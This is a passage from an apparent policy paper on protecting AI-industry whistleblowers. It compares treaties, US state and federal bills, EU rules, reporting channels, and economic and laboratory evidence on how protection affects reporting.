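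Roche counts a channel only if the law mentions it explicitly, so the ratings need caution. The United States is among the 34 because of the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees. Yet in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) the Supreme Court applied that act to an air marshal who had told a reporter about security cuts on flights. A statute can therefore give broad protection without naming a channel. But the survey includes only states that already have a law for public-sector whistleblowers, which excludes China, so the world as a whole probably does worse than the sample.

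Roche concludes that states may need more guidance and coordination, because national laws vary widely even though international advice is fairly consistent. The ILO still has no whistleblower convention. Convention 190 came into force in 2021, almost six years after the Governing Body chose its subject. At that speed, a whistleblower convention chosen in 2027 would come into force in 2033.

An ILO standard that followed PSI's original proposal would not cover the staff of AI companies, but it could cover officials who test models for governments, such as those at the UK's AI Security Institute. The ILO's report gives particular attention to auditors, inspectors and others whose job is to find wrongdoing. They may face discipline if they fail to report a problem and retaliation if they do, and the main whistleblower statute sometimes does not cover them. A government evaluator whose minister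 wanted good relations with an AI developer could be in that position.

### Anti-corruption treaties

The treaties that do deal with whistleblowers in general are about corruption. Nearly every state, including the United States and China, is a party to the 2003 United Nations Convention against Corruption. The ILO's 2022 report describes Article 33 as requiring states to protect people who report corruption, but under the text, which Roche quotes, each state only "shall consider" protecting people who report offences to the competent authorities in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A state can therefore comply by considering such protection and deciding against it.

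Article 32, on witnesses, is firmer and requires states to take appropriate measures, within their means, to protect witnesses and experts who testify about corruption, and their relatives where appropriate. States therefore have a much stronger duty to protect a whistleblower once she testifies, but her employer will often have punished her long before then.

Both articles apply to a fixed set of offences, such as bribery and embezzlement. Article 33 would be relevant if the tester discovered that her company had paid a government evaluator to overlook the deleted questions, but not if the company had deleted them without bribing anybody.

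The Council of Europe's Civil Law Convention on Corruption, which opened for signature in 1999, is stricter but has fewer parties. Article 9 requires states to provide "appropriate protection against any unjustified sanction" for employees who reasonably suspect corruption and report it in good faith to "responsible persons or authorities". This covers reports to managers as well as officials, and punishments short of dismissal. GRECO, the Council of Europe's own anti-corruption body, argued that the good-faith condition does not fit with officials' legal duty to report, since a true report is useful even if made out of spite.

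The table compares these treaties with the ILO's, for the four countries that host the best-known AI developers.

| Treaty | Whom it protects | Against what | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO Convention 158 | Employees who complain to an authority | Dismissal | France |
| ILO Convention 190 | Workers on any contract who report violence or harassment | Any retaliation | France, United Kingdom |
| UN Convention against Corruption, Article 33 | Anyone who reports a corruption offence to an authority | Unjustified treatment, but states need only consider it | All four |
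| Civil Law Convention on Corruption, Article 9 | Employees who report suspected corruption | Unjustified sanctions | France |

The United States and China have joined only the one that commits them to least.

### A whistleblower channel in an AI treaty

A treaty on AI could do more, but the first one, the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on AI, has no clause on whistleblowers. Researchers who study how states could check each other's compliance with stricter agreements take whistleblowing more seriously, because staff may notice a violation that satellites and inspectors miss.

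In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent ways to verify rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. Three rely on hardware: security features built into the chips and two kinds of monitoring device attached to them. The other three, including whistleblower programmes, rely on people. When the methods are combined, each can catch what another misses. A government that learned to fool the monitoring devices would still have to stop every engineer who knew about it from reporting it. Much of the hardware does not exist yet or has had little testing, whereas states could set up a reporting channel with existing means.

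Arms control shows why such a channel would need more than an email address. The Biological Weapons Convention has had no inspection system since it came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran a huge weapons programme. Western governments understood the programme properly only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. He could not have reported it safely at home, because the state that would have investigated his complaint was the one violating the treaty.

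If a government broke an AI treaty's limits on training, or helped a company to do so, national employment law would not protect an engineer who knew, and she might face prosecution for espionage. The treaty would have to let her report directly to an international body, oblige every party to exempt such reports from its secrecy laws, and provide for asylum for her and her family. Parties would also need protection against false reports, since a rival could use one to trigger an inspection and learn a competitor's secrets. The body could reduce that risk by checking a report against chip records or other evidence before asking for access.

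Governments may refuse to exempt reports about military AI from their secrecy laws. A weaker treaty could cover only civilian developers and require each state to protect staff who report to the international body as it protects those who report to its own regulators. The treaty would have to say that states "shall" protect these staff, not that they "shall consider" doing so. Staff would still get only as much protection as national law provides. In the United States, many AI workers would therefore gain a new place to report but little protection for doing so, unless Congress passed a law like S. 1792.

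## Reporting to more than one regulator

An international AI body would add to an already long list of possible recipients. The tester's logs could interest a state attorney general because her company published a false safety summary. They could also interest the SEC if the company told investors that the model had passed, and a privacy regulator if they show that the company trained the model on medical records. None of these bodies has power over the whole problem, so it matters whether the law lets her report to several of them and whether a body that receives her report must tell the others.

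### Four ways to arrange the recipients

Some laws protect a worker only if she reports to one named body, as Dodd-Frank does with the SEC. Others require her to try recipients in a fixed order. Under France's strict version, in force from 2016 to 2022, a worker had to tell her employer first. She could go to an authority if the employer did nothing within a reasonable time, and could go public if the authority had not dealt with the report within three months. The order did not apply in cases of grave and imminent danger. Parliament dropped the employer-first step when it implemented the EU Whistleblower Directive, but New York's section 740 still has a milder version of that step.

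A law with a free choice lets the worker report to any body on a list, or to several at once. In the last design, a single office takes every report and passes it to whichever bodies can act. Germany comes close to this. Its Federal Office of Justice receives reports on most subjects, although the financial and competition regulators keep their own channels. In France, a worker who can't tell which of several dozen authorities to approach may write to the Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog that directs her report to the right one.

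The four laws in the table all protect reports to an employer as well, so it lists only outside recipients.

| Law | Design | Outside recipients | Must a recipient pass the report on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1792, if enacted | Free choice | A regulatory or law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress | No rule |
| SB 53 | Free choice from a short list | California's Attorney General or a federal authority | It may, but need not |
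| EU Directive | Free choice of authority, then a fixed order before going public | Authorities that each state designates, and EU bodies | Yes, if it has no power over the matter |
| British prescribed list | Free choice, limited by subject | Dozens of regulators, each for its own subject, and members of the House of Commons | No general duty |

The Directive provides much of the benefit of an entry point without requiring one. An authority that cannot deal with a report must send it securely to one that can, within a reasonable time, and tell the worker that it has. If the tester in Paris sent her logs to the wrong regulator, her report would be delayed by some weeks, but she would still be protected.

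British law also protects a worker who is honestly mistaken about a regulator's remit, provided she reasonably believes that her concern falls within the subject for which the list names that body. This does not cover bodies missing from the list, which seem to include the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute is probably the British body best able to understand a tester's logs, but a tester at Google DeepMind who reported to it would have to meet conditions close to those for going to the press.

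### Whether S. 1792 covers state and foreign agencies

S. 1792 protects reports to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" but does not specify which government's. A tester might therefore not know whether it covers reports to the New York Attorney General or the European Union's AI Office.

The tester has a good argument that the bill covers reports to state agencies. Its list of recipients closely resembles the one in Sarbanes-Oxley, which says "a Federal regulatory or law enforcement agency", but the bill leaves out the word "Federal". Its drafters used that word a few pages earlier to limit one kind of AI violation to breaches of federal law, and courts usually assume that such a difference is deliberate. A company would reply that the other recipients in the list, the Attorney General and Congress, are federal, so the agency must be too. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The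 AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, recommend adding state regulators and state attorneys general by name, so they evidently doubt that the present wording is enough. The tester would probably win, but she would have to pay for the lawsuit that settled the question.

Even then, she could not report everything a state might want to know. A worker who told New York that her company had not published the safety plan required by the state's RAISE Act would be reporting neither a breach of federal law nor a danger, so Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover breaches of AI-related state law.

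Reports to foreign agencies may not be protected. In *Small v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that a federal ban on gun ownership by people convicted "in any court" did not cover a man convicted in Japan. It read the phrase to mean American courts because Congress normally legislates about domestic matters. A judge could easily read "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" the same way. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets is narrower still, since it names federal, state and local officials, as LawAI explains. An employee in San Francisco who sent test logs to regulators in Brussels could therefore lose her job and face a trade secrets claim.

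The US Senate bill protects a report to "a" regulatory agency without requiring it to be the competent one, so a worker would not have to guess which regulator has power over a new kind of danger. Convention 158, by contrast, protects recourse only to "competent" authorities. However, the bill's protection for people who testify or assist in an investigation requires an "appropriate" agency. A worker might therefore be protected when she sends in her report but have less protection when the same agency calls her to give evidence.

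### Digital Realty and the cost of a single recipient

Paul Somers was a vice president at Digital Realty, a property company that owns data centres, from 2010 to 2014. He told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law, and the company dismissed him soon afterwards. He had not contacted the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley protects internal reports, but he missed its 180-day deadline for filing a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department. He sued instead under Dodd-Frank, which allows six years to sue and doubles a winner's back pay.

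Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information about a securities violation "to the Commission", meaning the SEC. But its ban on retaliation also covers disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley protects, including reports to a supervisor. In a 2011 rule, the SEC interpreted the ban as protecting people who reported only to their managers, but lower courts were split on that reading. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), Somers argued that the ban would make little sense if it excluded these people. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him, holding that the definition applied throughout the section and that Congress had written the section to get people to tell the SEC.

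The government had warned that this would hurt lawyers and auditors, who often have to raise a problem inside the company before they may report it outside. The Court answered, correctly, that a worker who has reported to both the SEC and her company is protected even if the company punishes her for the internal report. But this doesn't help a worker whose company dismisses her before she reports to the SEC, so the rule gives a ruthless company an incentive to dismiss internal reporters quickly.

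The decision matters for AI because some people want a single recipient for reports. LawAI suggests that, if companies fear for their trade secrets, a law could protect only reports made to a designated office that can handle them securely. If Congress adopted that literally, the tester would not be protected if she told the head of testing about the deleted questions, though he is the person best placed to restore them. A law could still name one outside office if, like SB 53 and S. 1792, it also protected internal reports.

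### Shared work in nuclear power and aviation

Under S. 1792, a worker could report a danger to any agency on the list but would have to take a complaint of retaliation to the Labor Department. American nuclear power and aviation have long worked this way.

Suppose an inspector at a nuclear plant reports faulty welds and loses his job. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can examine the welds and order repairs. It can also fine the company for punishing him, which its rules forbid, but it can't give him his job back. The Labor Department can order the company to reinstate and pay him, but it has no power over the welds. He needs both agencies, and if he assumes that telling the NRC is enough, he may miss the 180-day deadline for complaining to the Labor Department.

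The NRC and the Labor Department signed an agreement in 1982 to exchange information and cooperate while each kept its own responsibilities. In 1992 Congress barred the NRC from delaying action on a substantial safety hazard because a retaliation case is pending. It also barred the NRC from treating the Labor Department's rejection of a retaliation complaint as evidence that the hazard does not exist. The second rule is important because a company may have had a good reason to dismiss a worker who was right about the hazard.

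Neither rule made the NRC pursue the retaliation itself. In 1993 its inspector general concluded that the agency was not protecting whistleblowers adequately. It had investigated few of the harassment complaints it received and had largely left them to the Labor Department, whose cases could take years. An NRC review team reached similar conclusions the next year and recommended that the agency take a more active part. Because the Labor Department shared responsibility for these complaints, the NRC had been able to justify waiting.

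In aviation, when an airline worker complains of retaliation, the statute requires the Labor Department to notify the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) of the complaint and its substance. Under a 2002 agreement, the FAA investigates the safety problem while the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles such complaints for the Labor Department, investigates the dismissal. A mechanic who complains only to get his job back may therefore alert the FAA to a dangerous aircraft.

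This arrangement depends on both agencies doing their jobs competently. The Labor Department's inspector general reported in 2010 that about 80% of OSHA's whistleblower investigations had left out at least one essential step. The FAA, a safety regulator, also failed in 2007, when a supervisor let Southwest Airlines keep flying 46 aircraft after the airline disclosed that it had missed compulsory checks for cracks on them. Two FAA inspectors who had failed to get the agency to act took their concerns to Congress and to the office that handles federal employees' disclosures. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's local office had grown too close to the airline.

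S. 1792 borrows the aviation procedure but omits its most useful step, notice to the regulator. The aviation statute requires the Labor Department to notify both the employer and the FAA of a complaint, while the bill requires notice only to the people named in the complaint, including the employer. If the tester complained about her dismissal and described the deleted questions, the bill would not require the department to tell anyone who could examine the model. The omission may be accidental, since the FAA does not oversee AI developers and Congress has not yet named an AI regulator to take its place. Congress could fix this by requiring the department to send each complaint to a designated technical office.

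### What a second and third report add

Suppose the tester is considering three bodies, each of which would act on her report with probability 0.3. If she reports to all three and they decide independently, the chance that none acts is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34, so the chance that at least one acts is about 0.66. Reporting to all three gives no advantage over reporting to one if they always decide alike. That could happen if all three asked the same government laboratory whether the logs were alarming and followed its advice.

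Each report also adds to the risk that her name leaks. If each body leaks it with probability 0.05, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak among three is 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.14. The table adds two more arrangements. In one, each body relies on the others to act, so its own chance of acting falls to 0.1. In the other, a central office removes her name and forwards 80% of reports to the three bodies, which then decide independently. All the figures are invented.

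| Arrangement | Chance that at least one body acts | Chance that her name leaks |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Three bodies that decide independently | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Three bodies that always decide alike | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Three bodies that each leave it to the others | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| One entry point that removes her name and forwards 80% of reports | 0.53 | 0.05 |

If the regulators decide independently, two extra reports raise the chance of action by 0.36 and the chance of a leak by 0.09. The extra reports are worth making unless the whistleblower thinks a leak is about four times as bad as action is good. If the regulators decide alike half of the time, the chance of action rises by only 0.18, and that threshold falls to about twice as bad.

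Reporting to three bodies is worse than reporting to one if each waits for the others and its chance of acting falls below about 0.11 as a result. The entry point does well because only one office holds the whistleblower's name, but the result depends on that office forwarding her report. If it forwarded 40% of reports instead of 80%, the chance of action would fall to 0.26, lower than if she had reported directly to a single body. Removing her name also protects her less if the logs identify her.

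### Several recipients or one office

The best argument for allowing reports to several recipients is that AI problems do not fit within one regulator's powers. California's Attorney General can penalise a false safety summary, while the SEC polices what companies tell investors. If a worker could report to only one of them, part of her report would fall outside that regulator's powers. The Southwest case gives another argument, since the inspectors needed somebody outside the FAA because the FAA itself was the problem. An AI regulator that depended on developers for access to their models, or recruited its staff from them, could become as accommodating as the FAA was.

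Expertise is also limited and divided among agencies. A prosecutor can recognise a false statement, but may need outside help to judge whether a test result is fair when the company announced 200 questions and used 160. The legal power and the technical skill may well belong to different bodies, and the tester can hardly be expected to know which body has which.

Companies have reasonable objections. Three investigators may ask for the same documents and witnesses at different times, and a company that satisfies one may still face the others. Each agency may assume that another is handling the matter, as the NRC did. Each additional copy of the logs increases the risk of theft. A legal office accustomed to consumer complaints may lack secure storage for a model's answers about biological weapons, whereas a national laboratory probably has it.

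LawAI proposes that federal law establish a formal reporting process, through a hotline or a designated office. It suggests housing the process in an agency that already handles sensitive information about AI security. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, would be a natural choice if it continued to collect reports from frontier developers. Workers would then have an obvious place to go, and companies would worry less about their secrets. Railroad and trucking laws already direct agencies to set up such processes for security problems.

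Beri and Baker also want a central office for the industry, but they put more weight on attracting reports than on containing them. Their office would accept anonymous reports through a lawyer or an online platform, protect its records against hackers, and advise people who are unsure whether they have reasonable grounds. They stress staffing because, by one account, 30 to 50 people at the SEC's whistleblower programme sift tens of thousands of tips a year. An understaffed central office could leave many reports unread.

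Gitau and colleagues would instead lengthen the list. They would protect disclosure to state agencies, and also to the public if a report inside the company or to an authority has failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious. This is close to the Directive's fixed order for going to the press. It would give workers a remedy when a regulator does nothing, which a longer list of regulators does not guarantee.

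These proposals are easier to combine than their advocates make them seem. Congress could let workers choose an agency, as S. 1792 would, and also create a central office for those who don't know which to choose. Agencies would need a duty to refer reports, as in the EU, and a rule that one of them takes the lead while the others remain free to act. They should pass on the worker's name only with her consent. Secret material could stay in the one office that can store it safely, where investigators from other agencies could examine it.

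Rewards need a coordinating rule too, or workers will have a reason to report first to whichever agency pays. Under the SEC's rule, if a worker first reports to her company, Congress, another federal agency or a state attorney general, and sends the same information to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats it as received on the earlier date. She can therefore go first to the agency best able to stop the danger without losing her priority for a reward.

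### Where an AI worker can report today

Until Congress creates an AI office, American workers must choose among bodies with overlapping powers. Most recently, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged people who know of dangerous or unlawful conduct at AI companies to use her office's secure whistleblower portal. *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity* (Gurrieri, 2026) dates the alert to 17 September 2026. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), the portal accepts anonymous complaints from any worker with relevant inside knowledge, and the alert names no company or investigation.

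James can use several laws. From January 2027, the RAISE Act will let her sue large developers that break its rules. The state's SHIELD Act already requires reasonable data security, and her office says it can bring civil cases under the federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An engineer who knows that her company's agents broke into other people's systems could therefore give James information to act on at once. A report of conduct that is dangerous but legal is less promising. The alert covers "unsafe" conduct, but in her own statement, quoted in Our Town Downtown's *Prosecutors vs. AI*, James invites information about AI technologies "that are violating the law".

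In November James announced a unit for AI safety, standards, enforcement and transparency, called ASSET. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) says that it will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and lend technical expertise to other investigations in her office. Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that the office was still looking for lawyers to staff it. Complaints that need a biologist or a machine learning engineer to assess them may have to wait.

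New York will soon have a second channel for reports. The RAISE Act requires a state office to set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, as IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, notes. The tester's discovery would probably not count as one, so the Attorney General's portal would suit her better. New York City may also start receiving reports, because the City Council is considering a proposal to give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

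New York's portal does not protect anyone from dismissal. A worker employed in New York can rely on section 740, which normally requires her to raise the matter with her employer first. SB 53 protects a worker in San Francisco if she reports to a federal authority or to "the Attorney General", which in a California statute means California's. If she used New York's portal, she would have to rely on section 1102.5, which does not expressly limit the agencies it covers to California's own. She could avoid a dispute over whether it covers New York's by sending the same report to California's Attorney General.

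Law-firm advice published on Mondaq warns AI companies that employees may now take concerns, well-founded or not, straight to James's office. It recommends checking whether internal reporting channels work. If companies follow that advice, the portal could improve internal reporting even at firms about which it never receives a complaint.

For the tester in California, the state's Attorney General is the obvious first choice outside the company. McGuireWoods (2025) notes that only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including false statements. Employees' reports go to the Attorney General, while companies' incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services. Either office may pass reports to other parts of the state government or to the federal government, but neither has to. A company could therefore describe an incident in reassuring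 terms to the Office of Emergency Services while its engineer reported the same incident to the Attorney General, and no one would have to compare the two accounts. From 2027 both offices must publish anonymised annual summaries, as Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025) noted before the governor signed the bill. The summaries will show whether employees are using the law, but they will come too late to connect two accounts of the same incident.

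A worker can report to the SEC if the company broke securities law, for example in how it marketed its technology or attracted investors, as the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* notes. Since 2020, the SEC's rules have required her to report in writing to get Dodd-Frank's protection.

In 2024, whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair alleging that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. Luskin recounts that the letter also reached Senator Grassley's office, and Grassley introduced S. 1792 the next year. The SEC could enforce its rule against impeding reports, but only Congress could extend a similar protection to dangers unrelated to securities. This is a good example of reporting to two bodies with different powers, even if the letter was only one influence on Grassley, who had championed whistleblowers for decades.

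The EU AI Office's anonymous reporting tool is the natural choice for reporting a breach of the AI Act that involves a general-purpose model. The Directive would not protect an employee in San Francisco, so she has reason to be careful about attaching documents that few people could have copied, since they could identify her.

Congressional committees can compel testimony and documents, but Congress cannot fine a developer or withdraw a model. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats who will chair committees from January have promised to investigate AI companies, and that some are lobbying against a select committee on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdictions. A worker may not know which committee will take the lead. That would matter less under S. 1792, which would protect a report to any member or committee.

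Current law protects only some employees who report to Congress. Section 4712 covers employees of federal contractors, and employees of public companies are protected when they report securities fraud. California's section 1102.5 covers testimony about lawbreaking to a public body that is conducting an inquiry, according to the bill summary on CalMatters, but protection for a private letter sent to a senator before any inquiry begins is less certain. SB 53's phrase "a federal authority" may include a member of Congress, though no court seems to have decided that.

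Congress is also the recipient least able to guarantee secrecy. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a senator who read the model's weapons answers into the record could not be sued. The tester would do better to write a letter that describes what the logs prove but leaves out the answers, and offer to show those to committee staff in a secure room.

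## What economic models and laboratory experiments predict

A worker who knows which regulators will accept her report still has to decide whether to make one. Economists treat the decision as a comparison of expected gains and losses. Let p be the chance that somebody acts on the report, V the value she places on that action, R the reward she can expect, q the chance that her employer retaliates, and C what retaliation would cost her. She reports if

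p × V + R > q × C

V can be expressed as the largest sum she would give up to have the danger fixed, though it is mostly not about money. Suppose the tester who found the deleted weapons questions would give up $500,000 to get the model withdrawn, and sees a 0.3 chance that a regulator acts on her logs. Her expected gain from reporting is $150,000. She also sees a 0.4 chance of being dismissed and losing $300,000 in pay and $700,000 in unvested shares, an expected loss of $400,000, so she stays silent. She would report only if the withdrawal were worth more than about $1.33 million to her.

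The table shows which term each legal tool changes. The figures are invented.

| Legal tool | What changes | Expected gain | Expected loss | Does she report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $150,000 | $400,000 | No |
| A ban on retaliation that halves the risk | q falls to 0.2 | $150,000 | $200,000 | No |
| Compensation for lost pay but not for shares | C falls to $700,000 | $150,000 | $280,000 | No |
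| A regulator with the staff to act twice as often | p rises to 0.6 | $300,000 | $400,000 | No |
| A $300,000 reward if the regulator acts | R rises to $90,000 | $240,000 | $400,000 | No |
| The ban and the compensation | q and C fall | $150,000 | $140,000 | Yes, narrowly |
| The ban and the reward | q falls, R rises | $240,000 | $200,000 | Yes |

No single tool is enough for this tester, but some pairs are. Some tools change two terms at once. For example, anonymity lowers q but may also lower p, because investigators find it harder to build a case around a witness they cannot name. In addition, p and q are fixed in the inequality, but in practice they depend on how the regulator and the company respond to reports and to each other.

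### Three models of how regulators and companies respond

Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, asked how often a regulator should follow up tips and how heavily it should punish the wrongdoers it catches that way. Their answer depends on why people report. The motives in their model are clearing one's conscience, concern for social welfare, and disgruntlement, according to *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020).

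The inequality helps to show why motive matters. A worker who wants a clear conscience gets most of her benefit from making the report, so she may report even if the regulator follows up only one tip in three. A worker who cares about the result reports less as p falls. She may also keep quiet if the penalty would bankrupt the company and put her colleagues out of work, whereas a worker with a grudge would welcome that penalty. Heyes and Kapur conclude that the best policy is not, in general, to set the highest possible penalties or to pursue every complaint, even when pursuing complaints costs nothing. A plausible reason is that firms under constant threat would spend more on avoiding complaints than the harm justifies.

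Beri and Baker judged that at least 87% of the whistleblowers in their sample had some moral motive. A regulator can't choose a policy from that figure, because it doesn't separate people who wanted a clear conscience from people who cared about the result. Many AI staff also have a financial reason to dislike heavy penalties on their company, because they own shares in it. If a penalty took 10% off the company's value, the tester would lose $70,000 on her shares even if nobody retaliated against her.

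Rewards attract dishonest workers as well as honest ones. Yehonatan Givati built this problem into a model published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 2016. Barnold Law's *'A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards' by Yehonatan Givati* (2015) quotes an earlier version, in which Givati assumes that employees always lose something by reporting, such as friends or future jobs, and that a false report has some chance of succeeding because an insider may be able to support it. He then looks for the reward that is best for society as a whole.

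These assumptions set a minimum and a maximum for the reward. Suppose that reporting costs any worker $60,000, and that a true report succeeds with probability 0.6 and a false one with probability 0.1. An honest worker who cares only about money would need a reward above $100,000 to report, while a dishonest one would need more than $600,000. Any reward between those figures attracts only true reports. If investigators were bad enough at their work that false reports succeeded half the time, the maximum would fall to $120,000. An AI regulator could therefore offer large rewards safely only if its staff could tell a real weapons result from a falsified log.

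A reward also has to compete with payments for silence. If the penalty is $1 million and the reward is 30% of it, a company that pays the tester slightly more than $300,000 to keep quiet still saves money. Paying that much to each of four people who had read the logs would cost more than the penalty, so a dishonest manager has a reason to let few people read them. An exit agreement that lets a departing employee keep her shares only if she never criticises the company works in much the same way as a bribe.

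Chassang and Padró i Miquel's 2019 model, as Mechtenberg and colleagues explain it, concerns the threat of retaliation. Suppose a manager warns a tester that he will dismiss her if a regulator ever turns up. If the regulator acts only on reports, the manager knows from a visit that she reported. The threat costs him nothing if she stays silent, because the regulator never comes and he never has to carry it out. Now suppose the regulator also inspects a fifth of companies each year without any report. The manager would then have to dismiss a silent tester about once every five years or show that his threat was empty. If replacing her costs $500,000, carrying out the threat would cost him an average of $100,000 a year.

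Unprompted inspections also make it harder to identify the reporter. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 30% chance that the tester reported, and the regulator inspects after 80% of reports and in 20% of cases where nobody has reported. When inspectors arrive, the chance that she reported rises to 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 63%. It would be 100% if the regulator inspected only after reports.

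The economic model implies that a regulator should commit in advance to not letting its inspections depend too closely on reports. This would be hard for an agency that has just heard about an AI model that helps people make biological weapons, but most of the benefit comes from the unprompted inspections. If the regulator inspected after every report and in 20% of other cases, the chance, given an inspection, that the tester had reported would be about 0.68, hardly more than before. Inspectors would expose her if they immediately asked for the logs she had sent, so they would have to request test records on every visit.

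### The Hamburg experiment

Whistleblower protection is hard to evaluate in real companies because regulators rarely know how much misconduct goes unreported. In a laboratory, researchers can observe all the misconduct. Mechtenberg and colleagues recruited about 650 people at the University of Hamburg, nearly all of them students. Each session had 30 rounds, and in each round a computer formed new groups of an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander.

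The employer could gain 50 points by choosing an option that made the bystander lose 70. Participants knew this option as "triangle" and the harmless one as "circle", but all of them were told that a fictitious law prohibited triangle. The employee saw the choice and could ask the prosecutor to investigate. The prosecutor saw only whether the employee had asked, and gained by investigating only if the employer was guilty. A guilty employer was fined 60 points if the prosecutor investigated.

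Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee, who then lost a wage of 40 points. The computer made some employees more productive than a replacement and others less productive, so the employer gained by dismissing the second group. Without protection, employers dismissed nearly all the less productive employees, whether or not they reported. They also dismissed 30% of the more productive employees who reported, although the employer lost 10 points each time. They almost never dismissed a more productive employee who had not reported.

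The researchers then varied the conditions for protection, which made dismissal impossible.

| | No protection | Any report protects | Protection if the prosecutor investigates | Protection only if he finds misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees reporting real misconduct | 76% | 97% | 90% | 92% |
| More productive employees reporting real misconduct | 64% | 89% | 81% | 80% |
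| Less productive employees making false reports | 23% | 81% | 72% | 19% |
| More productive employees making false reports | 14% | 38% | 27% | 5% |
| Share of reports that were true | 71% | 58% | 54% | 76% |
| Prosecutors investigating after a report | 93% | 65% | 79% | 79% |

Protection led employees to report far more of the real misconduct. But prosecutors became less willing to act on reports, so the share of misconduct that escaped detection rose from 29% without protection to 38% when any report gave the employee protection. Protection also did not deter employers. Those with less productive employees misbehaved 38% of the time without protection and 39% with it. Those with more productive employees misbehaved 42% of the time without protection and 56% with it, though that difference was not statistically significant.

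In the 2020 version of their paper, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider suggest that prosecutors may be cautious because they underrate reports once they know that reporters have something to gain. The earlier versions blamed false reports. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (2017) favoured protection that depends on proven misconduct, partly because prosecutors then made the wrong decision 23% of the time instead of 41%, and the abstract of *Whistleblower Protection* (2018) still blamed false claims. The researchers changed their conclusion because of the results in the last column of the table. When protection required proof, most false reports disappeared and the remaining reports were more reliable than those made without protection, yet prosecutors investigated only 79% of them, compared with 93% without protection.

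The finding on deterrence also depends on the job market. In two further versions of the experiment, a replacement was no more productive than the less productive employee, so the employer gained nothing by dismissing him. Prosecutors discounted reports about as much as before, but misconduct by employers with less productive employees fell from 50% to 32% when the researchers introduced protection. AI developers compete for scarce specialists, so these versions are closer to the situation of most safety testers, though not to that of a tester whose company wants to lay her off.

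A related experiment by Wallmeier suggests that the effect of protection depends on how the investigator responds. A manager could embezzle money, and an employee could report it to an authority. Protecting the employee with anonymity or a guarantee against losing money increased honest reports and reduced embezzlement, but it also increased false reports. Because the authority investigated every report, more reporting made embezzlement riskier for the manager.

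Wallmeier also measured how protection affected managers' trust in employees. After the reporting stage, the manager could entrust money to the employee. The money tripled in value, and the employee decided how much to return. Managers were more willing to entrust money to an employee who had seen them embezzle and kept quiet. When employees had both forms of protection, there was little embezzlement to keep quiet about, and managers entrusted significantly less. Some of the lost trust had come from employees' silence about embezzlement, so an AI company's safety team need not count all of it as a loss.

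### False reports and the reasonable-belief standard

An opponent could cite the Hamburg results to argue that the reasonable-belief standard in S. 1792 and SB 53 will encourage staff who expect to be fired to invent dangers, and that regulators will then start ignoring reports.

The Hamburg experiment does not test the main purpose of the reasonable-belief standard, which is to protect honest mistakes. The students playing employees always knew whether the employer had misbehaved, so every false report was a lie. The experiment therefore measures a drawback of lenient protection without measuring its benefit. The researchers also assumed that every report met the standard, but a real worker who made up a danger would fail it if her employer could show that she knew the danger did not exist.

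Protection in the laboratory was also stronger than any AI bill offers. One click made dismissal impossible. S. 1792 would still let a company dismiss a whistleblower for other reasons it could prove, so a poor performer with a well-documented record would gain little from a false report. The students in Hamburg also risked no harm to their reputations or careers by lying, so Mechtenberg and colleagues expect false reports to be less common in real workplaces.

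Protecting only workers whose reports prove true depends on good investigators. In a further test, reported in the 2017 version, investigations missed misconduct 30% of the time, so an employee who had told the truth could lose protection after her employer had learned of the report. Students reported real misconduct almost as often as before, but employers misbehaved more. The misconduct rate rose from 20% to 32% among employers with less productive employees, and from 46% to 65% among those with more productive ones. Misconduct was no longer significantly lower than when any report earned protection. Investigators are likely to miss some AI dangers too.

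The opponents are right that some workers will report to save their jobs and that investigators may become sceptical. The EU Directive's penalties for knowingly false reports deal with lying more directly. Scepticism is harder to fix by law, because prosecutors in the Hamburg experiment discounted reports even when most were true. A regulator could publish how many of the reports it investigates prove justified, which would give its staff a better basis for judging new ones.

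### Whether money crowds out conscience

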